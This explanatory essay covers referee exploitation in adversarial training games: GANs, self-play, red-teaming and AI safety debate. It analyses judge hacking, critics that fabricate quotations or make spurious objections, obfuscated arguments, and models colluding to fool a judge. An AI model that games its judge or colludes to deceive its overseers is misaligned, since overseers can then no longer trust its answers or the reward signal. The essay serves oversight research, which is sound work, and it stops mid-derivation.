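# Which player learns to exploit the referee in adversarial training games

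## Four adversarial training games and the referee in each

In an adversarial training game, two machine-learning models are trained by competing against each other, and a referee decides which one earns the reward. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which one model writes solutions to mathematics problems, a critic looks for errors in them, and a weaker language model, acting as referee, rules on whether the answer is right. In early runs, the critic's objections grew steadily longer. The referee was biased towards long texts, and the critic was soon winning on almost every problem, which must have included many that the other model had solved correctly.

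Referee exploitation means gaining reward from the referee's errors without doing the intended task better, as the critic did in those runs. It is usually called judge hacking when the referee is a language model. Either player can do it, and it is not obvious in advance which one will. This question arises in generative adversarial networks, self-play, automated red-teaming and debate, four kinds of game with quite different referees.

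### Reward, self-play and model judges

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task repeatedly and receives a numerical reward for each attempt. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The model is never shown a correct answer. In the variant used in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), the model writes eight answers to the same question, and the algorithm reinforces those that score above the group's average. A model trained this way can only learn behaviour that it already produces occasionally, and it will learn whatever the reward favours, whether or not the designers intended it.

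A short program can supply the reward for a mathematics problem with a known answer. No such program exists for a summary of a long document or a piece of open-ended research, so developers can use a second language model's verdict as the reward. Lyu and colleagues tested one such judge that accepted a lone opening brace as a correct answer on 63% of problems. But a flaw like this affects training only if the player finds it. The researchers planted 14 such tricks in the player's earlier training data and then trained it against several judges. Exploitation took hold in 12 runs. In only six of them was the first trick to take over the one the judge accepted most often. In all 12, that first trick had the highest product of two rates: how often the player produced it at the outset and how often the judge accepted it.

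In self-play, a model plays against itself or against a partner that trains alongside it, so its opponent improves at roughly the same pace. The two sides have the same job in a board game but different jobs in red-teaming and debate, where a single network often does both. The network gets one prompt for attacking and another for defending, and the algorithm updates the same weights with the rewards from both roles.

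### The four games

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, learns to produce images or other data that resemble a training set. *Generative Adversarial Nets*, by Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, compares the two players in a GAN to counterfeiters and police. The generator turns random noise into samples. The discriminator receives real and generated items and outputs the probability that each is real. It does better the more accurately it labels them, while the generator does better the more often its samples pass as real. The two players take turns updating, one step each in the original experiments. The discriminator is therefore both the generator's opponent and the referee that scores it, and it keeps learning throughout training. Another advantage it has over a debate judge is that it always trains on correct labels, because the training procedure records which items came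 from the generator.

In self-play under fixed rules, by contrast, training does not change the referee. *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a game of hide-and-seek between one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated world of walls, boxes and ramps. For the first 40% of each 240-step episode, the seekers cannot move and nobody scores, which gives the hiders time to build. After that, both teams act at every step. The hiders get +1 while all of them are out of sight and −1 when a seeker sees any of them, and the seekers get the opposite. Agents that stray too far from the play area lose 10 points. The referee is a physics engine together with a line-of-sight rule, and it has access to the complete state of the world. Go has the same form, with a rulebook in place of the simulator. The players alternate moves,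 and a scoring rule determines the result from the final position.

Automated red-teaming trains an attacker to write hostile inputs and a defender to respond well to them. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the attacker receives a seed request and rewrites it, making a harmful request stealthier or a harmless one look alarming. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt and replies. Classifiers that stay fixed during training then label whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender is rewarded for a harmless reply, and also for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one. The attacker is rewarded when the defender fails on either count. The game includes harmless seeds because a defender that saw only harmful prompts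 could win by refusing everything. Both players reason before they write, and neither the opponent nor the classifiers see that reasoning.

Liu and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of this game, the defender responds safely to every prompt at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The defender can always score zero with a bare refusal, so at equilibrium it scores at least zero on every prompt. But "safely" here means only that the reward model gives the reply a score of at least zero, so a harmful reply that the reward model wrongly passes also counts as safe.

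Other red-teaming systems also train an attacker against a defender but set up the game differently. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) gives the attacker and defender separate networks and allows rewards that do not cancel out. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) freezes the attacker while the defender trains, again with harmless requests mixed in, and compares the result to a GAN. As in a GAN, the players have opposed rewards, but the referee is a separate scoring function, whereas a GAN's discriminator scores the generator itself.

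In the debate game that Kenton and colleagues used for training, the proposer (Alice in the paper) writes a solution and the critic (Bob) then writes a critique of it. After length grew out of control in early runs, the researchers capped critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The judge reads the question, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is correct. It casts eight independent votes. If six favour the proposer, the proposer receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. One network plays both roles, and the judge is a smaller model that stays frozen, so it isn't updated while the players learn. The judge sees neither the players' private reasoning nor the reference answer, which the researchers use only for measurement. In a longer version, the proposer can rebut the critique before the verdict.

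Apart from penalties for overlong or badly formatted text, the two rewards in this debate always add up to one. This makes the game constant-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses, but such a game can still favor one player. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post that shares its title with the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton see a clear advantage for the critic, because it can fit its objection to a solution it has already read, while the proposer has to write a solution that will survive any objection. In the shorter version of the debate, the critic also speaks last.

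### Beating the opponent and exploiting the referee

A suspicious-looking win can come from exploiting the opponent rather than the referee. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an adversary trained to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2023. The adversary wins more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings by luring it into leaving a large ring of stones open to capture. The referee scores these games correctly, because KataGo really does lose the stones. KataGo beats professionals by playing better Go, but the adversary is a poor player that human amateurs can beat. Its losses to people whom KataGo would beat are good evidence that it is exploiting a weakness peculiar to KataGo.

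Another adversary from the same project is harder to classify. It tricks KataGo into passing too early, which ends the game. The Tromp-Taylor scoring rule used in computer Go then denies KataGo a large territory because it still contains a few enemy stones, which human players would ordinarily agree are dead and remove. Whether KataGo blundered or the rules gave the wrong result depends on whether the task is to win under those rules or to play Go as people play it. KataGo had trained under those rules, which favours calling it a blunder, but "the referee's error" can't be defined until the task is specified.

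A clearer example comes from hide-and-seek, where Baker and colleagues found that seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. The seekers were exploiting a flaw in the simulated physics rather than a mistake by the hiders. The simulator lets an agent push itself along even when it is off the ground, and the box it is gripping moves with it.

In debate, a critic can win by exploiting the proposer or the judge, and both kinds of win can appear in the same set of transcripts. A critic that catches a copying slip in the solution exploits a weakness of the proposer, and the judge is right to reject the solution if the slip made the answer wrong. A critic that fabricates a quotation from the solution exploits the judge. Kenton and colleagues saw both when they trained against a deliberately weakened judge. In a GAN, the two kinds of win are the same because the generator's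 opponent is its referee.

Both players can also exploit the judge at the same time. Suppose a designer rewards the attacker when the judge rates a prompt as dangerous, and the defender when the judge rates a reply as safe. A harmless prompt full of alarming words, followed by a bland reply, would earn both players a reward without teaching either anything about safety. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), a self-play system whose judge scores replies from 1 to 5, opposes the attacker's reward to the defender's to rule out degenerate solutions in which both objectives improve at once.

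Opposed payoffs remove the incentive in the core of the game, but extra reward terms can restore some of it. In the game of Liu and colleagues, the attacker earns a bonus when a classifier labels the rewritten prompt as keeping the seed's intent, and the defender loses nothing when this happens. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge a more basic limit. Debate gives an accurate signal only if both models try as hard as they can to win, and models that were already misaligned could collude to fool the judge. Their proposal relies on starting with models that do not yet collude and training them so that collusion earns no local reward.

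### Measuring exploitation

To detect exploitation, researchers choose a task whose correct verdicts (the ground truth) they already know, and withhold those verdicts from training. The typical sign is a reward that keeps rising while true performance stalls or drops. Kenton and colleagues saw this when they trained a proposer against the judge with no critic. Reward on held-out problems kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked and then declined, and the judge's verdicts matched the ground truth less and less closely.

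A judge makes a false acceptance when it passes a wrong answer, which favours the proposer, and a false rejection when it fails a right one, which favours the critic. The direction of the errors is therefore good evidence of which player is benefiting. Similarly, in red-teaming, passing a harmful reply as safe favours the defender, and marking a safe reply as harmful favours the attacker.

The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, condenses both kinds of error into one number. Let TP be the number of right answers accepted, FN right answers rejected, FP wrong answers accepted and TN wrong answers rejected. Then

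MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

*The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* (Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman, 2021) explains that the MCC is the ordinary correlation between verdicts and truth. It is −1 for a judge that is always wrong, 0 when the verdicts carry no information, and +1 for a perfect judge. Each row of the table below uses invented counts for 100 answers, of which 60 are right and 40 wrong.

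| | TP | FN | FP | TN | Proposer's reward | Critic's reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 54 | 6 | 8 | 32 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Proposer exploits the judge | 58 | 2 | 30 | 10 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Critic exploits the judge | 24 | 36 | 2 | 38 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| Both exploit the judge | 41 | 19 | 21 | 19 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.16 |

At the start, the judge accepts 8 of the 40 wrong answers, a false acceptance rate of 20%, and rejects 6 of the 60 right ones, a false rejection rate of 10%. The Matthews correlation coefficient is (54 × 32 − 8 × 6) / √(62 × 60 × 40 × 38), or about 0.71. The false acceptance rate rises to 75% when the proposer exploits the judge, and the false rejection rate rises to 60% when the critic does. These rates can change even if the judge is frozen, because the players have moved towards the texts it misjudges.

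The proposer's reward is 0.62 and the critic's is 0.38 in both the top and bottom rows, yet the verdicts in the bottom row are close to worthless. Total reward cannot rise in a constant-sum game, and when both players get better at misleading the judge, their separate rewards may not move either. A change in reward is just as hard to interpret. The critic in the third row has pushed acceptance down to 26%, but the unchanged judge of the top row would also accept about 26% of answers if the proposer got so bad that only 9 in 100 were right, so the reward curve would look the same in both cases.

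Baker and colleagues make the same complaint about hide-and-seek, where rewards can look the same whether the teams are improving evenly or have stopped learning. Kenton and colleagues tried to get around this problem by playing proposers from one point in training against critics from slightly earlier and later points. The proposer seemed to improve until about 40% of the way through training and the critic until about 25%. These results show when each player was learning, but determining whether it was learning mathematics or persuasion requires the ground truth.

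Accuracy is a poor substitute for the MCC when most answers are right. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, warn that accuracy can look far too good on imbalanced data. For example, if 90 of 100 answers are right and a judge accepts 89 of those and 9 of the 10 wrong ones, its verdicts are 90% accurate but its MCC is only 0.19.

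The coefficient has a weakness of its own, which matters because Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in the judge's MCC over training. Chicco and colleagues show that it can be rewritten as

MCC = √[φ(1 − φ) / β(1 − β)] × (1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate)

where φ is the share of answers that are right and β the share that the judge accepts. So the MCC can move while both error rates stand still. Keep them at 20% and 10% and let the proposer improve from 60% right to 90% right, and the MCC drops from 0.71 to 0.56 with nobody exploiting anything. In the debate experiments the effect was probably small. Accuracy there ran from roughly 65% to 75%, and over that range the same error rates would lower the MCC only from 0.70 to 0.68. When accuracy is falling back from its peak, as it did without a critic, they would nudge the MCC slightly upwards, so the decline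 seen in that phase needs another explanation, and judge hacking is the obvious one.

Lyu and colleagues used a narrower measure, the share of outputs that fit a known trick, are wrong according to a hidden answer checker, and still get past the judge. They counted exploitation only when this share rose at least five percentage points above its starting level in two consecutive tests, so that the judge's initial errors did not count. The measure suits a single player facing a judge. It would not detect a critic that had learned to get right answers rejected, because it leaves out false rejections. The MCC does reflect such a critic's effect, but it falls to similar levels in the second and third rows of the table, so identifying the player responsible requires looking at the false acceptance and false rejection rates separately.

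## Mathematical analysis of who gains from a referee's errors

In a debate between a proposer and a critic, three numbers are enough to work out what honest play and exploitation are worth to each side. Let p be the probability that the proposer's answer is right, A the probability that the judge accepts a right answer, and F the probability that it accepts a wrong one. F is then the false acceptance rate, and 1 − A is the false rejection rate. Suppose the proposer earns 1 when the judge accepts and the critic earns 1 when it rejects. The proposer's average reward is

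r = pA + (1 − p)F

and the critic's is 1 − r. A judge that never erred would have A = 1 and F = 0, so r would equal p, and the proposer could earn more only by being right more often.

### What honest play and exploitation earn

If the proposer raises p by a small δ, it gains δ(A − F), because right answers replace wrong ones and the judge accepts right answers more often. If it instead raises F by δ by learning to persuade the judge to accept wrong answers, it gains δ(1 − p), because the change affects only its wrong answers. The critic gains δ(1 − p) if it lowers F by δ by exposing wrong answers, and δp if it lowers A by δ by discrediting right ones.

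For example, using invented numbers, if p = 0.7, A = 0.9 and F = 0.3, then r = 0.63 + 0.09 = 0.72.

| Change | New r | Who gains | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer's persuasion lifts F to 0.9 | 0.90 | Proposer | 0.18 |
| Proposer's accuracy rises to p = 0.9 | 0.84 | Proposer | 0.12 |
| Critic's spurious critiques cut A to 0.4 | 0.37 | Critic | 0.35 |
| Critic catches every wrong answer, so F = 0 | 0.63 | Critic | 0.09 |

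For the proposer, the gains from accuracy and persuasion are closer than the table suggests. Point for point, accuracy raises its reward twice as much as persuasion does here (0.6 against 0.3), but persuasion has more room to improve. Raising p to 1 gives r = A, and so does raising F to A. A proposer whose wrong answers pass the judge as often as its right ones therefore gets the same reward as one that is never wrong. The reward alone gives no reason to prefer accuracy over persuasion, so a lot depends on which is easier to learn.

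Learning either to be accurate or to pass off wrong answers also weakens the proposer's incentive to learn the other. Once F reaches A, greater accuracy no longer raises the proposer's payoff, and if F rises above A, the proposer does better by being wrong. A nearly perfect proposer has few wrong answers to pass off, so it gains little from learning to do so. Two training runs with the same payoffs could therefore end very differently, depending on what the proposer happened to learn early.

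The critic's position is worse from the start. It gains only (1 − p)F = 0.09 by catching every wrong answer, but would gain pA = 0.63 by getting every right answer rejected. This imbalance grows as the proposer improves. At p = 0.95, with the judge's error rates unchanged, catching every wrong answer gains the critic 0.015, while spurious critiques that cut A to 0.4 gain it 0.475. At p = 1 there are no wrong answers to catch, so the critic can win only through false rejections.

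This matters even if the critic does not intend to deceive anyone. Its reward is p(1 − A) from rejected right answers plus (1 − p)(1 − F) from rejected wrong ones. False rejections make up a quarter of its wins at p = 0.7 but nearly three quarters at p = 0.95. At the higher value, an algorithm that reinforces whatever came before a win will mostly reinforce attacks on correct work.

By contrast, when the proposer is weak (p = 0.2), 57% of its reward comes from wrong answers that the same judge let through, compared with 12.5% at p = 0.7. So, other things being equal, the proposer should be more likely to learn to exploit the judge on hard problems, and the critic should be more likely to do so on easy ones.

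The formula also applies to the other games, with some relabelling. In red-teaming, p is the share of the defender's replies that are safe, so if the defender is almost always safe, the attacker can win mainly by getting safe replies marked as harmful. In a GAN, none of the generator's samples are real, so p is zero and F is the generator's entire reward. A board game with exact rules has A = 1 and F = 0, so neither player has any errors to exploit.

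The formula leaves out how hard each change is to learn, which mattered in the experiments of Lyu and colleagues. It also assumes that A and F can change independently, but harsh critiques would probably lower both. If they halved both, the proposer's gain from accuracy, A − F, would also halve, from 0.6 to 0.3. Training would still push the proposer towards right answers, but more weakly, even though the judge would be rejecting most of them.

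### The advantage of moving last

The critic writes after it has read the answer. To see what this is worth, let J(a, c) be the probability that the judge accepts answer a after reading critique c. For any given answer, the critic picks the critique that makes J smallest. The proposer's best choice is then the answer that survives the strongest critique, and it gets

max<sub>a</sub> min<sub>c</sub> J(a, c).

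Now suppose the critic had to commit to a critique before seeing the answer. The proposer could pick the best answer to that particular critique, and it would get min<sub>c</sub> max<sub>a</sub> J(a, c) instead. The proposer can never do worse under this second arrangement. For any answer a and any critique c,

min<sub>c′</sub> J(a, c′) ≤ J(a, c) ≤ max<sub>a′</sub> J(a′, c).

The left side doesn't depend on c and the right side doesn't depend on a, so the inequality still holds if we choose a to maximize the left side and c to minimize the right side. This gives max-min ≤ min-max. The difference between the two is the critic's last-mover advantage.

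An invented example shows how large the effect can be. The proposer has two correct proofs of the same result, one short and one detailed, and the critic has two stock complaints. The entries are the judge's acceptance rates.

| | "Steps are missing" | "Needlessly complicated" |
|---|---|---|
| Short proof | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Detailed proof | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The proposer can get at most 0.4 if the critic reads the proof before choosing, and at least 0.8 if the critic must commit in advance. If both choose at the same time and may randomise, the proposer gets 0.6 by using each proof half the time. Both proofs are correct, so every rejection is an error. Letting the critic read the proof first, rather than making it commit in advance, therefore raises the false rejection rate from 20% to 60%.

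However, the two sides of the inequality can be equal. If the judge would accept some correct answer whatever the critic wrote, J would always be 1 for that answer, and the critic would gain nothing by moving last. Turn order helps a player exploit the judge only if the judge's errors depend on what that player writes.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, the paper that proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, measured the advantage of moving second in a toy game. Two players, one honest and one lying, disagree about which handwritten digit a picture shows. They take turns revealing a total of six pixels to a judge that sees nothing else. The honest player won 81.5% of games when the liar moved first but only 67.4% when the honest player moved first. When the liar had to name its false digit before play began, the figures were 90.4% and 87.4%. This requirement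 cut the second player's advantage from about 14 percentage points to 3, which suggests that much of the benefit of moving second comes from being able to adapt one's claim.

Adding a rebuttal b gives the proposer the last word, and the value of the game becomes max<sub>a</sub> min<sub>c</sub> max<sub>b</sub> J(a, c, b). If the proposer can stay silent, and silence doesn't change the judge's opinion after the critique, adding a rebuttal can't make the proposer worse off, whether its answer is right or wrong. Suppose spurious critiques have cut A to 0.4 in the worked example and left F at 0.3, and rebuttals then raise both by 0.4. The proposer's reward recovers from 0.37 to 0.77, but A − F is still 0.1, so the verdicts are no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A rebuttal improves the judging only if it helps right answers more than wrong ones. Arcadia Alignment, a research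 group, has tested this with the same minimax game, selecting the best of many sampled arguments instead of training the players.

Irving and colleagues suggest three other remedies, which are having both sides make their statements at the same time, having the judge compare two debates with the roles swapped, and giving the disadvantaged side bonus points, as the second player receives in Go. In the payoff model above, a fixed bonus would balance the totals without changing anyone's incentives, because adding a constant to r doesn't change the gain from each kind of improvement. Simultaneous statements do change the game, as the proofs example shows.

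### Why debate might favour the truth

The worked example looks bad for debate, but it holds the judge's error rates fixed, and debate's supporters hope that competition will reduce them. Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that whether this is true in a particular setting is an empirical question. In the payoff model, the claim means that good arguments from both sides raise A and lower F.

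The theoretical support for debate is an analogy with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. In the analogy, a fast algorithm H takes the place of the human judge. Unaided, H can deal only with problems that are easy to solve. If one player supplies an answer x and H checks it, H can deal with problems whose solutions are easy to check. If a second player can then raise an objection y, the first player wins if there is an x such that H(x, y) accepts for every y. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every", and is thought to extend the range of problems. When the number of turns may grow with the size of the question, debate can handle all of PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time.

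Counting primes shows how this works. Alice states how many primes there are up to some huge number and how many there are up to half of it. If her total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no winning reply.

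The theorem assumes that the players have unlimited computing power and play optimally, and that the judge carries out its final check without error. Irving and colleagues also want players of similar strength, because a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob can't refute. Both players in their game may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. The critic in a proposer-critic game, however, must attack whatever it is given, so its honest winnings vanish as p approaches 1.

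*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge needs to read very little. Alice writes down the result of every step of a computation, and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer and checks only that step. For a computation of s steps, the judge needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, or 23 bits for about a million steps. Again, the players are all-powerful and the judge makes no errors.

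This efficiency could be dangerous if the judge is fallible, because a player can turn a rare error into a frequent one. Suppose the judge would wrongly fail one correct step in a thousand, always the same ones. If it inspected a step at random, it would wrongly reject a correct computation 0.1% of the time. But Bob chooses the step, and a computation of 5,000 steps has a better than 99% chance of containing at least one that the judge gets wrong. Bob wins if he can recognise it. Similarly, Alice can place a false step where the judge would pass it.

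### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a problem that arises even when the judge gets every individual step right. In their debates on physics questions, which used human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was flawed somewhere, although neither could say where.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest example is RSA-2048, the product of two primes and too large to factor by any practical known method. The honest debater uses a standard test to show that it has prime factors. The dishonest debater denies this, picks a number X, and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without locating a factor. Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would work, since the honest debater could explain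 that the test is easy and factoring is hard. They were more worried about the physics arguments, where they found no such difference in difficulty.

The strategy they describe is quite general. The dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that would probably be true if its answer were right but has roughly even odds of being true if its answer is wrong, then argues that the sub-claim supports the answer. After repeating this enough times, the debater is either defending something true or has collected several false premises that nobody has managed to refute.

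The judge then sees a complicated argument in which nearly every step it could check is correct. One side says a flaw is unlikely, and the other says there is bound to be one. A long, delicate honest argument looks the same to the judge, but in that case the dishonest side is the one claiming there is a flaw. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, checking ten at random finds the flaw 1% of the time.

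Which player gains depends on what the judge does when nobody can point to a flaw. If the judge accepts the argument, F is high and the proposer gains from obfuscation. If the judge rejects it, A is low for every long argument, and the critic gains by raising vague doubts about correct work. Barnes and Christiano found no rule that would separate obfuscated arguments from correct ones. They concluded that debaters with limited computing power can establish an argument only if it is short enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough to remain correct unless it contains many flaws.

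*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) offers one way around the problem, which is to require the proposer to write out an argument that a human could in principle check from beginning to end. The critic points to a step and the judge checks it, much as in the protocol above. The honest side can then win with a reasonable amount of computation, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. Because the full argument has to exist, the method can't be used for conclusions that a model can reach only by shortcuts it can't spell out.

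Prover-estimator debate addresses the objection more directly, and it again lets the players zoom in on part of an argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduces the protocol. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true, but doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a sub-claim where she thinks Bob's estimate is off and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen sub-claim until they reach something a human can judge. Alice earns a reward in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she gets its direction right.

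Suppose Alice offers ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither player knows which. Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. Because Alice can't locate the false one, whichever she picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 0.1 and she gains little. If she hides the flaw the same way at the next level, the error shrinks to about 0.01.

The main theorem shows that an honest Alice can secure an average reward of at least 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> on almost all questions, where d is the depth of the debate and ρ measures how fragile her argument is. It also shows that for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who limits her average reward to that amount multiplied by the share of questions she gets right, plus a small error term, so lying reduces her reward. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected the original theorem's definition of fragility.

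Fragility matters because Bob can also be dishonest. An argument is ρ-stable if shifting the probability of each sub-claim by at most ε changes the probability of the conclusion by at most ρε. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most of them do has ρ = 4. A long chain of deductions in which every step is essential is much more fragile, and Bob can defeat it by slightly lowering the probability of each step. The theorem guarantees nothing for an honest Alice if all her arguments are of that kind.

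The protocol resolves doubt in favour of the critic, Bob, who wins when neither player can locate a flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety, which is reasonable if false acceptances are the greater danger. But the remaining errors should be mostly false rejections, which benefit the critic.

The numbers are also less favourable than "comparable effort" suggests. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/256. The bound on Bob's computation contains a factor of 2<sup>3q</sup>, where q is the number of sub-claims per round. This factor is about a billion for ten sub-claims. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small language models in this game and found that the models did not learn the behaviour rewarded at equilibrium.

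### Judges with systematic errors

None of these theorems shows that debate corrects a biased judge. Most of them define the right answer as the one a long, careful process would reach if it could consult the judge on every relevant point, and they prove that debate reaches the same answer with far fewer consultations. Under this definition, the judge's consistent mistakes are part of the right answer.

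Random errors are much easier to deal with. The version of doubly-efficient debate for noisy judges guarantees that the judge accepts true claims at least 60% of the time (A ≥ 0.6 in the notation above) and false ones at most 40% of the time (F ≤ 0.4). This guarantee is weak for one debate, but if the errors are independent, a majority vote over 101 debates raises the 60% to about 98%. But if the judge has a fixed blind spot, all 101 debates can go wrong together.

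This version also requires that small changes in the judge's answers change the result only slightly. Formally, if the judge's chance of saying yes shifts by at most δ on every question, the chance of the final answer being yes must shift by less than Kδ, for some constant K. This covers a judge that is slightly off everywhere, but not one that is completely wrong about a few questions, because δ is the largest shift on any question and would then be 1. The work the protocol requires grows with K², and the constants are large. As written, with K = 1, it draws roughly 20 million samples to check a single disputed step, though the paper's focus is how the work grows, not how large it is.

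An example from the same paper shows how systematic error can affect the game. A model reviewing research on caffeine and learning leaves out a study and states a 75% probability that a human would call the study flawed. The critic objects, so raters look at the study. The model wins if about 75% of them see a flaw, so it is rewarded for predicting their judgments. If most raters wrongly distrust a sound method, the model wins by predicting that they will. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when the judge gives wrong answers on some subset of questions.

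There are good reasons to expect such subsets. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn that human evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors in oversight protocols. According to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), optimisation makes the problem worse by concentrating an AI system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. If this is right, values of A and F measured before training may be a poor guide to the judge's later errors.

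*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a partial fix. It assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, though we don't know which, and lets Bob overwrite the judge's answers on any set of questions up to that fraction. With unbounded players, Alice can win only if she has an argument that would survive errors on any ε fraction of questions. The rule lets the critic exploit the judge's errors so that the proposer can't rely on them. Like prover-estimator debate, it accepts more false rejections in return for fewer false acceptances.

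Irving acknowledges the difficulty of deciding which questions the fraction refers to. A judge might be wrong on 1% of the questions people ordinarily ask, while trained debaters steer nearly every debate into that 1%. A commenter on the post objected that a narrow dispute may involve only a tiny fraction of all possible questions, so Bob's allowance could cover every relevant question, and Alice would lose even when she was right. It is also hard to measure ε where nobody knows the correct answers. The reply in the discussion was that designers could raise ε until debate stopped being useful and then reduce it a little, which is a practical compromise and doesn't establish safety.

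Another option is to remove the critic. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally able players, one of them truthful. They construct proofs in which a single prover convinces a judge who spot-checks a few answers. One family of these proofs works for computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the judge's answers change. By definition, such a computation also tolerates a judge who is systematically wrong on a small fraction of the questions. With no critic, nobody is rewarded for false rejections. But many arguments aren't robust in this way, and Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no such method can work for every computation.

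So only arguments with some redundancy survive systematic error, and only when the errors cover a small enough part of the questions put to the judge. The prover-estimator theorem also has a stability condition, but it applies to Bob's estimates. The theorem still assumes that human judgement is correct in the final round, and the paper leaves systematic human error to future work.

### Four explanations that experiments could contradict

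The mathematics suggests four explanations for which player learns to exploit the referee. Each predicts what should happen when an experimenter changes only one feature of the game.

If payoffs determine which player learns to exploit the referee, it should be the one with more to gain from the referee's errors than from honest improvement. Making the problems easier should then shift exploitation from the proposer to the critic, and penalizing the critic for winning with a false objection should reduce its exploitation. Finding that the same player exploits the referee whether the proposer is right 20% or 95% of the time would count against this explanation. Irving and colleagues point to another payoff effect that experiments could look for. When only winning counts, a player that is behind has reason to gamble, and misleading the referee may be one way to gamble. Graded scores should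 make this less attractive.

According to the turn-order explanation, the player that sees more of its opponent's play before making its last move has the advantage. If so, the critic should mislead the judge less often when the proposer gets the final word or both sides make closing statements at the same time. If it misleads the judge just as often, something else must be responsible.

A third possibility is that the exploiter is whichever player learns faster or has the larger network. If so, changing how often each player updates should change who exploits the judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for every update to the prover, so that the prover always faces a nearly optimal reply. That could keep a proposer honest, but on this explanation it could also produce a critic that learns the judge's weaknesses first. Irving and colleagues describe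 a cycle in which both players become honest and forget how to expose lies, and then one starts lying again and wins. It would count against this explanation if a large change in the update ratio made no difference to who exploited the judge. It would also count against it if the same role kept winning when one network played both, although one role could still be harder to learn than the other.

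The kind of referee may matter most. A judge that tends to trust confident solutions should favour the proposer, and one that tends to trust objections should favour the critic. Swapping one judge for the other should therefore change which player learns to exploit the referee, even if the players, payoffs and turn order stay the same. An exact checker should leave neither player anything to exploit. If the same player learns to exploit both kinds of judge, the referee's bias can't be what determines the exploiter.

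These explanations overlap, because the value of moving last depends on how easily the judge's verdict can be changed, and the payoffs depend on the judge's error rates. A critic's win in a particular run is therefore weak evidence for any of them. Experiments are more useful when the explanations predict different winners. For example, on easy problems where the proposer speaks last, the payoff explanation favors the critic, while the turn-order explanation favors the proposer. Replacing the judge in that game with one biased the other way would then test whether the referee matters more than payoffs or turn order.

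## GAN experiments, where the referee is also a player

A generator is rewarded only when the discriminator makes errors. This reward can't distinguish real progress, where the generator's samples come to resemble the training data in quality and variety, from exploitation, where it finds images that the current discriminator happens to misjudge.

Researchers usually tell these apart with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which plays no part in training. A separately trained classifier turns real and generated images into lists of features, and the FID compares the mean and spread of the two sets. A lower FID is better, because it rises when the generated images are unrealistic or leave out whole kinds of image.

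### The objective and two ways it fails

Let x be a real image, z a draw of random noise, G(z) the image that the generator makes from it, and D the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an image is real. The original GAN objective is

min<sub>G</sub> max<sub>D</sub> E<sub>x</sub>[log D(x)] + E<sub>z</sub>[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The discriminator tries to raise this quantity and the generator tries to lower it.

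For a fixed generator, we can work out the best possible discriminator one image at a time. If an image has density p in the real data and q among the generated samples, it contributes p log D + q log(1 − D). Setting the derivative to zero gives p/D = q/(1 − D), so

D*(x) = p(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

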